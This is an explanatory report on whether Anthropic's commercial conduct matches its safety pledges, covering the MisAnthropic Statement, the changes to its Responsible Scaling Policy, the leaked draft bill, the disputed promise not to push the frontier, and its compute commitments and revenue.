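# Gaps between Anthropic's safety brand and its commercial conduct

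## Anthropic's safety promises and the charge against them

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence (AI) company. Its main product is Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot, a programming tool and an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They were led by the siblings Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Anthropic presents itself as the AI company that puts safety first, but a growing number of critics, including some former allies, say its conduct does not match that claim.

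Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with so powerful a technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not get on. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, $124 million from a group led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, it called itself "an AI safety and research company". In the announcement, Amodei expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term", but his goal was to build more capable systems and then deploy them for people's benefit, so the plan allowed for selling AI from the start. The company trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and had begun offering it to outsiders by March 2023.

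Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against stockholders' interests. Its charter gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares, the company must also weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Willison (2026), a software developer, found in the company's Delaware filings that the 2021 version of the charter used the phrase "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" instead. Neither version ranks safety above profit. The charter alone can't settle whether a given contract or product release betrays it, and critics have mostly looked for firmer commitments in the company's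 other statements.

### What "Core Views" said the company was for

The fullest early statement is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on March 8, 2023. The company observed that the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and that models improved predictably as it increased. It therefore thought AI would likely match or exceed people at most intellectual work, perhaps within a decade. It also warned that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that competition might push companies or governments to deploy systems they had no good reason to trust.

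Anthropic justified building the kind of systems it worried about by arguing that safety research has to happen on frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. It said that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Anthropic also argued that researchers need to see how their methods hold up as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone must have access to them to show it. The company called the need for such research a major reason for its existence.

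"Core Views" also warns that safety-minded research could speed up the technology it was meant to make safer, and says Anthropic must make "every effort" to avoid that. It adds that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It calls this a balancing act but offers no rule for choosing between the two risks.

Anthropic said its actions would depend on how hard safety proved to be, and it described three scenarios. If safety was easy, it would help spread the benefits of AI and deal with misuse and social disruption. If safety was hard but achievable, it would find safe training methods and pass them on. If safety was close to impossible, it would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. It added that one should act as though the worst case might be true until there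 was enough evidence against it.

Most of this describes intentions, and it is hard to show that anyone has broken an intention. Two of the plans are more definite. Anthropic said it planned to make commitments, legible to outsiders, to develop models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met. It also planned to let an independent organization evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. The first plan led to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, first issued in September 2023.

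### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, writers and technologists published a three-sentence statement titled *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the signatories, Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself "could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build it first". They are referring to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. They also accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

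The signatories explain in a short preamble why they singled out Anthropic. They write that its rivals are racing too, but only Anthropic portrays itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. Their complaint is therefore largely about the safety brand, which is the reputation for putting safety first that a company builds through its statements, policies and structure. Someone could accept the whole complaint and still think Anthropic is more careful than its competitors.

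The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. In its press announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS described itself as having "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in CAIS's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that CAIS had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed.

The list is an odd mix of people, and the organizers meant that to be noticed. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the physicist Max Tegmark have long warned that AI could end in catastrophe. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier development. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded the "effective accelerationist" movement, whose followers want AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models.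 Rumman Chowdhury works on the social harms of algorithms. The list also includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, three Fields medalists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, told Constantin (*Not a safe AI company*, 2026) that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

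That breadth is evidence of wide distrust, but it is much weaker evidence about what Anthropic did wrong, because no single course of conduct could satisfy both Elmore and Verdon. A few signatories also have business interests in the field. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI and now runs another AI company. None of this makes the charges false, but they have to be judged on the record rather than on who signed them.

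According to Constantin, CAIS specifically charged that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to stock-market investors as a core advantage, that it removed the RSP's commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. "Quietly" does not describe the February change, at least, since Anthropic published it openly as version 3.0 of the policy.

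People closer to the company have made related complaints. According to Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026 after three years at Anthropic, alarmed by what he had seen. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold stands, some at substantial cost, and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he still finds that culture inadequate. He thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short. How one judges Anthropic then depends a good deal on how hard one thinks the safety problem is.

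### The complaint about present harms

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that Anthropic never had a high safety standard to abandon. She says that since its first safety policy, the company has paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to harm from AI already in use, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People have misused Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware, and cybersecurity researchers say that someone recently used it to steal Mexican government data. Khlaaf says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety", meaning that the company has stopped keeping up an appearance that no longer serves its interests.

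Khlaaf disagrees with many who signed the November statement. They mostly take Anthropic's warnings seriously and accuse the company of ignoring them, while she doubts some of the warnings. In a November 2026 WIRED feature, which the AI Now Institute's *Press* page summarizes, she separated real safety concerns from claims about extinction that she considers unsubstantiated. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make a similar point about the whole industry. They argue that people choose which risks to name and measure, and that when companies treat risk as a technical property of models, questions about rights, accountability and remedy are overlooked.

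If Khlaaf is right, Anthropic could keep every promise it has made about catastrophic risk and still be failing at safety. In "Core Views", the company said it was very concerned about short-term as well as long-term effects on society, and pointed to its research on bias and harmful outputs. This shows that Anthropic had not overlooked present harms, but not that they could stop a release in the way that a catastrophic risk could, on paper. Critics can also hold Anthropic to one of the values in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a promise to be good to its users, a term it defines broadly to include anyone its technology affects.

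### Anthropic's account of itself

Anthropic answers the general charge by arguing that commercial success is part of how it makes AI safer. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had set out to prove that a careful AI developer can also "succeed commercially" and to get its rivals to compete with it on safety, and that it remained true to its vision. This is the theory of a race to the top, in which a successful, careful company leads rivals to copy its safety practices. Amodei (2025) described the company's outlook in less strategic terms in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, writing that AI "should be a force for human progress, not peril". To him, that means making useful products, speaking honestly about risks and benefits, and working with anyone serious about getting this right.

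On this account, Anthropic should have large revenues and strong models if its plan is working. To show a contradiction, a critic therefore has to identify a difference between what the company promised or argued for and what it did, not just point out that it makes a lot of money.

### Four kinds of gap and five questions

Some gaps are much worse than others. The plainest is a broken promise, where the company acts against a commitment that is still in force. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the RSP, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. If Anthropic had continued without those safeguards while that version was in force, it would have broken its promise.

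A company can also rewrite a promise before it takes effect. If Anthropic deletes a pause clause before it requires a pause, the company has not broken its promise. But anyone who joined or invested because of the clause has lost what they relied on, and outsiders learn to trust the company's next promise less.

Another kind of conduct breaks no promise but conflicts with the company's public advocacy. Racing toward recursive self-improvement while warning the world about it would be an example. Such conduct is easier to defend, because a person can sincerely want a rule for everybody and see little point in following it alone. Whether that defense holds depends on what acting alone would achieve.

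The least clear disputes concern promises that outsiders inferred and Anthropic denies making. One is over whether Anthropic told its early backers that it would stay behind the frontier. The answer depends largely on private conversations and on how much a listener can reasonably read into a general statement of caution.

To compare cases of such different kinds, it helps to put the same five questions to each:

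- What did the company say?
- What did it do?
- Who disclosed it, and when?
- What reason did the company give?
- What did the conduct earn it, or cost it?

Disclosure matters because announcing and defending a change, rather than waiting for it to leak, gives people a chance to object. The last question bears on sincerity because a company can easily adopt safety measures for show if they cost nothing, and a compromise that brings in no money is hard to blame on greed.

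The charge of "self-serving regulation" stems from a dispute in October 2026. After arguing for months for federal rules on advanced AI, Anthropic drafted a bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. The public learned of the text when a version was leaked to the press, and only then did Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, explain it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his statement. Cimino wrote that policymakers had asked what Anthropic's proposals would look like as legislation, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's newest ideas about pacing AI development were not yet ready to become law.

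Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He replied that Congress learns from a draft bill what its author is asking for, and that a company that opens with weak terms has shown what it would settle for. He found the text stronger in some ways than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others, but it would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. A single federal rule would presumably have been convenient for a company that sells in every state, though nobody has quantified the benefit. The harm to Anthropic was easier to see, since the leak angered people who had until then been inclined to defend it. Anthropic broke no promise, but there may be a gap between the regulation it argued for in public and the regulation it was ready to accept in private.

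## Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Several early supporters of Anthropic believed it had promised to keep up with the best AI systems without releasing anything much better than its rivals had. In March 2024 the company launched Claude 3 and announced that it led the field. Some supporters concluded that Anthropic had broken the promise, but employees replied that the company had never made such a promise.

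### What Anthropic said in public

Critics often quote a sentence from "Core Views", Anthropic's March 2023 essay on its strategy: "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic was explaining why it generally did not publish its capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems better at tasks of any sort. The sentence expresses a wish and sets no limit on which models Anthropic would sell.

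The essay's next lines come closer to a release policy. Anthropic said it aimed to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing them, and gave Claude as an example. It had at first kept Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and started deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. That is close to the rule the early supporters had in mind, since Anthropic had apparently held a model back because it was too far ahead. But this was a single decision, and Anthropic did not promise in the essay to repeat it.

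The decision to hold Claude back seems to have been hard. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile in TIME, reports that Amodei faced it in the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees and its staff were in awe of what they had built. He knew that a release could bring fame and fortune, but he worried about the consequences. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the market that Anthropic might have opened. Holding Claude back was therefore a costly signal, an act too expensive for a company to be likely to take if its stated values were only marketing. It is good evidence that Anthropic's caution in 2022 was real, though it can't show how long the company meant to stay cautious.

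On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2022, Amodei said Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead", building models far bigger than other organizations' or stirring up hype. He said it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". By the time he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment. Amodei said Anthropic had not caused that acceleration, but that afterwards the company "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". His remarks suggest a company slightly behind the leaders in the first interview and level with them in the second. He made no promise about releases in either passage.

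### What people say they heard in private

The stronger claims rest on private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a forum post about a later model, quotes those words. Moskovitz's account is first-hand, but his original post is no longer up and people now know it from quotations.

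Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave a fuller first-hand account. He said he had discussed Anthropic's scaling plans with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. He understood that Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give the public access only to "second-best models". It would wait for somebody else to release a more capable system before catching up, so that it could stay relevant without adding to the race.

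The two accounts support each other, but they describe different rules. Moskovitz's version forbids a launch that meaningfully advances the frontier, which leaves room for a small lead. Gwern's version rules out even a small lead in public but allows a large one inside the company. Gwern also described his takeaway as an impression and did not say that Amodei had used the word "promise". People might well remember slightly different versions of either a general strategy explained in conversation or a firm commitment they had heard a year or more earlier.

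The other reports are weaker:

- A critic of the company has written, relying on unnamed sources, that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, came away with the same belief as Moskovitz.
- In a 2023 forum discussion of the company's essay, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter was already puzzled, because Claude seemed to have been ahead of the public state of the art when it came out.
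- In 2024 a participant in another discussion said that an Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022. The participant did not name the employee or publish the exact words.

Stein-Perlman quotes one Anthropic employee by name, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, as saying that the company wanted to avoid "making things worse", with examples including advancing capabilities and race dynamics. Stein-Perlman thought that staying behind was "definitely Anthropic's vibe around 2022" but never a hard public commitment. The evidence supports both claims. Too many people describe the same attitude for it to be an invention, but hardly anyone can quote a statement in which Anthropic committed to staying behind.

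### The 2023 fundraising plan

In April 2023, a month after "Core Views" appeared, TechCrunch reported on the plan Anthropic was showing investors for its next funding round. The plan described a future model that would take about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Anthropic predicted in it that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

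Critics took this as proof that Anthropic was telling different people different things. They argued that if Amodei had assured Moskovitz that the company would never gain a meaningful lead, he couldn't honestly tell other investors that he was aiming for an unassailable one. They also doubted that anyone would invest so much in a company that had pledged to sell a product no better than its competitors'.

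Gwern, whose recollection the critics were relying on, didn't think the two stories conflicted, since a company can be far ahead in its laboratory without offering its best model to the public. He sketched a market with two leading developers, in which newcomers stay out because they know that either leader could cut its prices or release an improvement it had been holding back. Investors could still make a good return from the company in second place. To show what investors will accept, he pointed out that OpenAI had raised enormous sums while telling backers to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Another participant suggested that "anyone" meant new entrants and not OpenAI, but that is a strained reading of a pitch for so much money.

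The plan is strong evidence that by spring 2023 Anthropic intended to train some of the best models in the world. It's weaker evidence of deceit, because both first-hand accounts are about what the company would release rather than what it would train. The plan also came after ChatGPT, so Amodei may have meant what he said in October 2022 and changed his mind over the winter.

### Claude 3 and the models after it

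For a while, Anthropic's products fit the rule Gwern described. He noted that Claude 2, released in 2023, could take in longer documents than other good models but was substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

The launch of Claude 3 in March 2024 ended that. Anthropic said the models set new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It said the largest, Claude 3 Opus, beat its peers on most common tests, including tests of undergraduate knowledge, graduate-level reasoning and basic mathematics. It described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and wrote of pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities.

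Whether Opus moved the frontier was less clear. Defenders of Anthropic pointed out that, apart from one test of graduate-level science questions, Opus did not do much better than the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and did worse than a newer version that OpenAI had released in November 2023. Moskovitz's version of the rule might have allowed a lead that small. Critics replied that if Opus was ahead, Anthropic had done what people understood it would not do, and if it wasn't, the advertising was misleading.

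One commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a 2024 forum post defending the release, was willing to discount the advertising because marketing staff often write things that a company's leaders and engineers don't believe. Another replied that nobody could hold an organization to its commitments if its public statements didn't count as evidence. The second argument is better here because a pledge not to advance the frontier was supposed to keep rivals from feeling pressure to speed up, and a claim to lead the field creates that pressure whether or not test scores support it.

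The post defended the release on other grounds, arguing that if OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and attract most of the investment, while several comparable companies would have to split the money and compete away the profits. One commenter asked whether that meant competition leads to worse products. The argument assumes that total investment stays about the same, and it does not address the complaint about honesty, which mattered more to many of the people involved. In a poll of forum users that both sides cited, most respondents did not think that releasing Claude 3 had made AI more dangerous.

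Later models made it clearer that Anthropic had stopped following whatever rule it had in 2022 about pushing the frontier. In June 2024 it said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed competitors' models on a wide range of tests. On May 28, 2026 it released Claude Opus 4.8, which it said surpassed similar models from OpenAI and Google at agentic coding and financial analysis, as Tech Brew's *The underdog era* reported. The same day, it announced a $65 billion funding round, which its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said would help it "stay at the research frontier", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

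### How employees and others answered

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, gave the most detailed reply from inside the company. In the discussion under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, he said he had talked regularly with senior staff before he was hired and had never heard any of them promise not to push the frontier. He could remember the idea coming up only once before Claude 3, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider. He agreed that people at Anthropic used to talk about thinking carefully before releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety, but said it was clear to him that these were "not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy". He attributed the rest to an honest miscommunication and "a game of telephone".

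The telephone explanation works well for the second-hand reports, but not for Moskovitz or Gwern, who were describing their own conversations with the chief executive. If there was a misunderstanding, it happened in those conversations. Other employees reportedly conceded a little more than Hubinger did. They said the company might have been generally trying to stay behind the frontier a couple of years earlier, but that this was never an explicit policy.

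Hubinger also said that by 2024 Anthropic had a more definite strategy of writing commitments into the RSP that would keep it from contributing to catastrophe, then scaling and deploying only within them. On this view, the RSP was the real promise, and critics were holding the company to a rumor. But the RSP tied safeguards to how dangerous a model was, regardless of what competitors had released, so a company could follow it fully and still build more capable models than its competitors. Critics complained that nobody had told them the RSP replaced the earlier attitude, and some had read it as an extra restriction on a company that would stay at or behind the frontier anyway. Anthropic has since loosened the RSP. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, the company no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if another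 company has released one first.

Some people with no stake in defending Anthropic put much of the blame on the listeners. They argued that members of the AI safety community tend to treat statements of intention as promises, and that frightened people hoping for one responsible company had read a solemn promise into a few conversations and a line in an essay. Another commenter thought the supposed pledge was never believable, because no commercial company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment would keep it for long. That may be a good reason not to have relied on the pledge, but it does little to excuse anyone who made it.

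Critics had a fair answer to the charge of wishful thinking. Over a period of years, several people had picked up the same supposed misunderstanding from different members of the company, and it favored Anthropic. Engineers worried about AI would more readily work for a company they believed was not racing. It is harder to establish that the belief helped Anthropic raise money. Jaan Tallinn, who led the first funding round, has written that the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He thought it plausible, though unclear, that having investors who shared the founders' concerns had helped them recruit.

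### What kind of gap the record supports

Anthropic is not known to have published any promise between 2021 and 2024 to stay behind the frontier, so the charge that it broke a public promise fails. The case is better described as a promise that outsiders inferred and the company's staff deny. There is also good evidence that Anthropic changed its strategy without announcing it. In 2022 it kept a model off the market partly because of the effect a release might have, and two years later it was advertising its lead. ChatGPT is a plausible reason for the change, and Amodei more or less gave that reason in 2023, but he did not tell the people who had relied on the old approach that it was over.

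A commenter under *Anthropic AI made the right call* suggested that staff had either actively spread the idea that Anthropic promised not to push the frontier, known about the misconception and let it stand, or not known about it. It remains unproven that staff spread the idea, but they could no longer have been unaware of it by March 2024, when employees were arguing about it in public. Yet in June, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, Stein-Perlman was still complaining that Anthropic had not clarified its commitments. A short statement that the company had never had such a policy, or had dropped it, would have been enough. Its silence is the hardest part of this episode to excuse, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a conversation.

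Whatever Anthropic wrote down in 2022 when it decided to hold Claude back is the record most likely to settle the dispute. If an internal policy barred releases that went beyond the public state of the art, and Amodei described it to investors as binding, then Moskovitz was right and the company owed him notice when it changed. If Anthropic instead weighed the effect on the race as one consideration among several, Hubinger's account looks much stronger. Emails or notes from Amodei's talks with Moskovitz would show how he presented it. Anthropic now keeps a public list of its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, but it can't show what Amodei told people in private four years earlier.

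## Compute commitments and revenue targets

Frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. Anthropic has signed multi-year contracts to buy or rent it, called compute commitments, with payments scheduled as far ahead as 2045. Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders knew about these deals mostly from leaks and suppliers' announcements. On October 26, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock listing, known as the S-1, and over the next three weeks it added many of the missing figures in amendments. Critics who accuse the company of racing point to this spending, so it matters how much Anthropic owes, what the money buys, and what would happen if the company slowed down.

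### Revenue and cash

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the latest result first appeared in a November 2 amendment.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that revenue grew about 47% in the third quarter, after about 144% in the second. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

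By Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Headlines about losses of more than $80 billion in that period are misleading. Mowshowitz explained that Anthropic's value had risen, which forced it to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares.

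Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, and could borrow another $14.8 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The stock sale nearly doubled those reserves. Anthropic closed the offering of 1.127 billion shares, at $83 each, on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* reported that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it (Zinner, 2026).

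### Why the published totals disagree

Anthropic puts its purchase commitments and leases signed by early November at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. One critic, in a list of the company's compromises, gave a figure of $500 billion, and Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

The lower figure probably comes from reports in September. A confidential draft of the prospectus showed at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave almost the same sum. Several deals then grew. Between the draft and the November amendment, the minimum for Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, and the minimum for Google rose from $111.1 billion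 to $121.3 billion. The maximum for SpaceX had already risen from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion by October.

The October filing added to the confusion because Anthropic left the totals in its table of commitments blank, and journalists had to add up what they could find:

- Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases.
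- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of deals to a further $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity for delivery from 2028. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, described the $417 billion as future leases, so Forlini's total may leave out much of the cloud spending.

Mowshowitz published his estimate two days after the October filing, before Anthropic had given a total, and it was about a tenth too low. The $500 billion figure was a fair summary of the September reports but is now well out of date.

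Anthropic could end up paying more or less than the $895.4 billion in commitments it has disclosed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the company expects another $150 billion to $175 billion of payments under deals with no fixed price, which it left out of the total. About $213.8 billion of the total belongs to arrangements that someone has a right to end or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, which leaves about $682 billion on firmer terms. Roughly half of the $895.4 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

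### What Anthropic can cancel

Four suppliers account for about $397 billion. The terms below come from Sean's account of the amended filing and Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
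| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

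Anthropic must pay for all the capacity it promised to buy from Google and Amazon, even if it uses less. In the September draft, the leases on Broadcom equipment came to about $161.2 billion, and neither side could cancel them unless the other defaulted.

SpaceX is the large exception. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described the first agreement in May, at $1.25 billion a month. By October, Anthropic had added capacity that will bring the monthly bill to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all of it. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) assumed that Anthropic would drop this contract first. However, SpaceX can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic also risks losing the capacity.

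Anthropic's smaller suppliers may fail to deliver. About $34.9 billion of its deal with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda can't secure the lease on its site. Nscale, a company founded in 2024, has to use its best efforts to find financing for its share. Anthropic became the main customer for Nscale's West Virginia campus after Microsoft withdrew from the project, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*.

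Anthropic's prospectus does not name every supplier. The company has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, but Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that deal only in Akamai's filings. The omission may not be significant, given the size of Anthropic's other commitments. But most of what the public knows about the contracts comes from a leak and from disclosures required by securities law, so the disclosures are weak evidence that Anthropic is unusually open.

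### How much growth the contracts require

Early reports put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67.2 billion. At that rate, the $800 billion in commitments equals about 12 years of revenue. Using Anthropic's final figures for both revenue and commitments, it equals about 13 years.

Anthropic doesn't have to pay the whole amount at once, so the payment schedule is more informative than the ratio. About $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $378 billion more is due between then and the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year. Compute and infrastructure cost 58% of revenue in the third quarter. If that share held, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times its third-quarter rate, to support payments of $116 billion a year.

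That is within reach if the boom continues. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic would take in about $194 billion over the next four quarters if revenue kept growing at the third-quarter pace, but only about $82 billion if growth kept slowing. Other figures are less useful for predicting revenue. Before the listing, analysts at PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. They derived that range from the valuation, not from a company forecast. Anthropic has also reportedly told investors about a market worth more than $30 trillion, but that is the size of the whole market, not a forecast of Anthropic's sales.

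Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. It also said it expected its growth rate to decline. Kahn pointed out that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that the company had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract in June.

Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on growth. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request, subject partly to targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months. Google can delay the money tied to those targets. It bought about $10 billion of shares in November, leaving $10 billion available. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion as the two companies reach milestones for computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that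 Broadcom also lends Anthropic money for chip rent. A slowdown could therefore reduce Anthropic's financing as well as its sales, although Google's remaining $10 billion is small compared with Anthropic's own reserves.

### What a pause would cost

If Anthropic stopped developing stronger models and its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level through 2030, it would take in about $288 billion. It would owe about $447 billion under its contracts, and perhaps $85 billion more for salaries and other costs if those stayed near their third-quarter level. The shortfall would be around $245 billion, roughly equal to the cash and investments it held in September plus the proceeds of the stock sale.

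This crude estimate suggests that Anthropic could afford a pause of several months, and possibly much longer. It might drop the SpaceX contract, and it could serve customers with chips it had been using for training. The greater danger is that customers would leave for better models. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter partly because its models had compared poorly with rivals' for a while. Revenue still rose by almost half that quarter, so a brief weakness does not drive every customer away, but a two-year pause would put Anthropic at much greater risk of losing them. If rivals paused too, customers would have fewer alternatives.

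The contracts, which Anthropic chose to sign, therefore make a long pause by the company alone very expensive. They do not prove that it wants a race, because a company that sincerely planned to be the most careful developer at the frontier would also need a great deal of compute and might sign the same deals. Anthropic also broke no promise by signing them, since "Core Views" set no limit on spending or revenue. But critics can fairly say that Anthropic has weakened its own ability to act on its warnings. Even executives who mean to stop if a model looks too dangerous will find the decision harder with payments of about $116 billion a year coming due.

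### Serving customers and training models

Spending on compute counts as racing only if it helps to build more capable models. Some of Anthropic's purchases clearly served existing Claude users. The Information reported that the company had scrambled to sign deals because it had not expected so much demand for its programming tool, Claude Code, and its office agent, Cowork. Anthropic told investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

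The expensive short-term compute fits this explanation. Anthropic says it buys this capacity when demand is high and plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that one SpaceX customer, which Bloomberg had identified as Anthropic, accounted for about $5.0 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. That matches Anthropic's short-term bill, although neither company has confirmed that the two figures cover the same payments.

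The accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest the opposite. Kahn reported that serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion, and that compute for research and development cost $9.7 billion. The second figure probably includes researchers' pay and other expenses, because Zinner reported that all compute and infrastructure came to 55% of revenue, or about $9.0 billion. Even if the whole $2.4 billion went on compute, about $6.6 billion, or nearly three-quarters of the compute bill, went on something other than serving paying customers.

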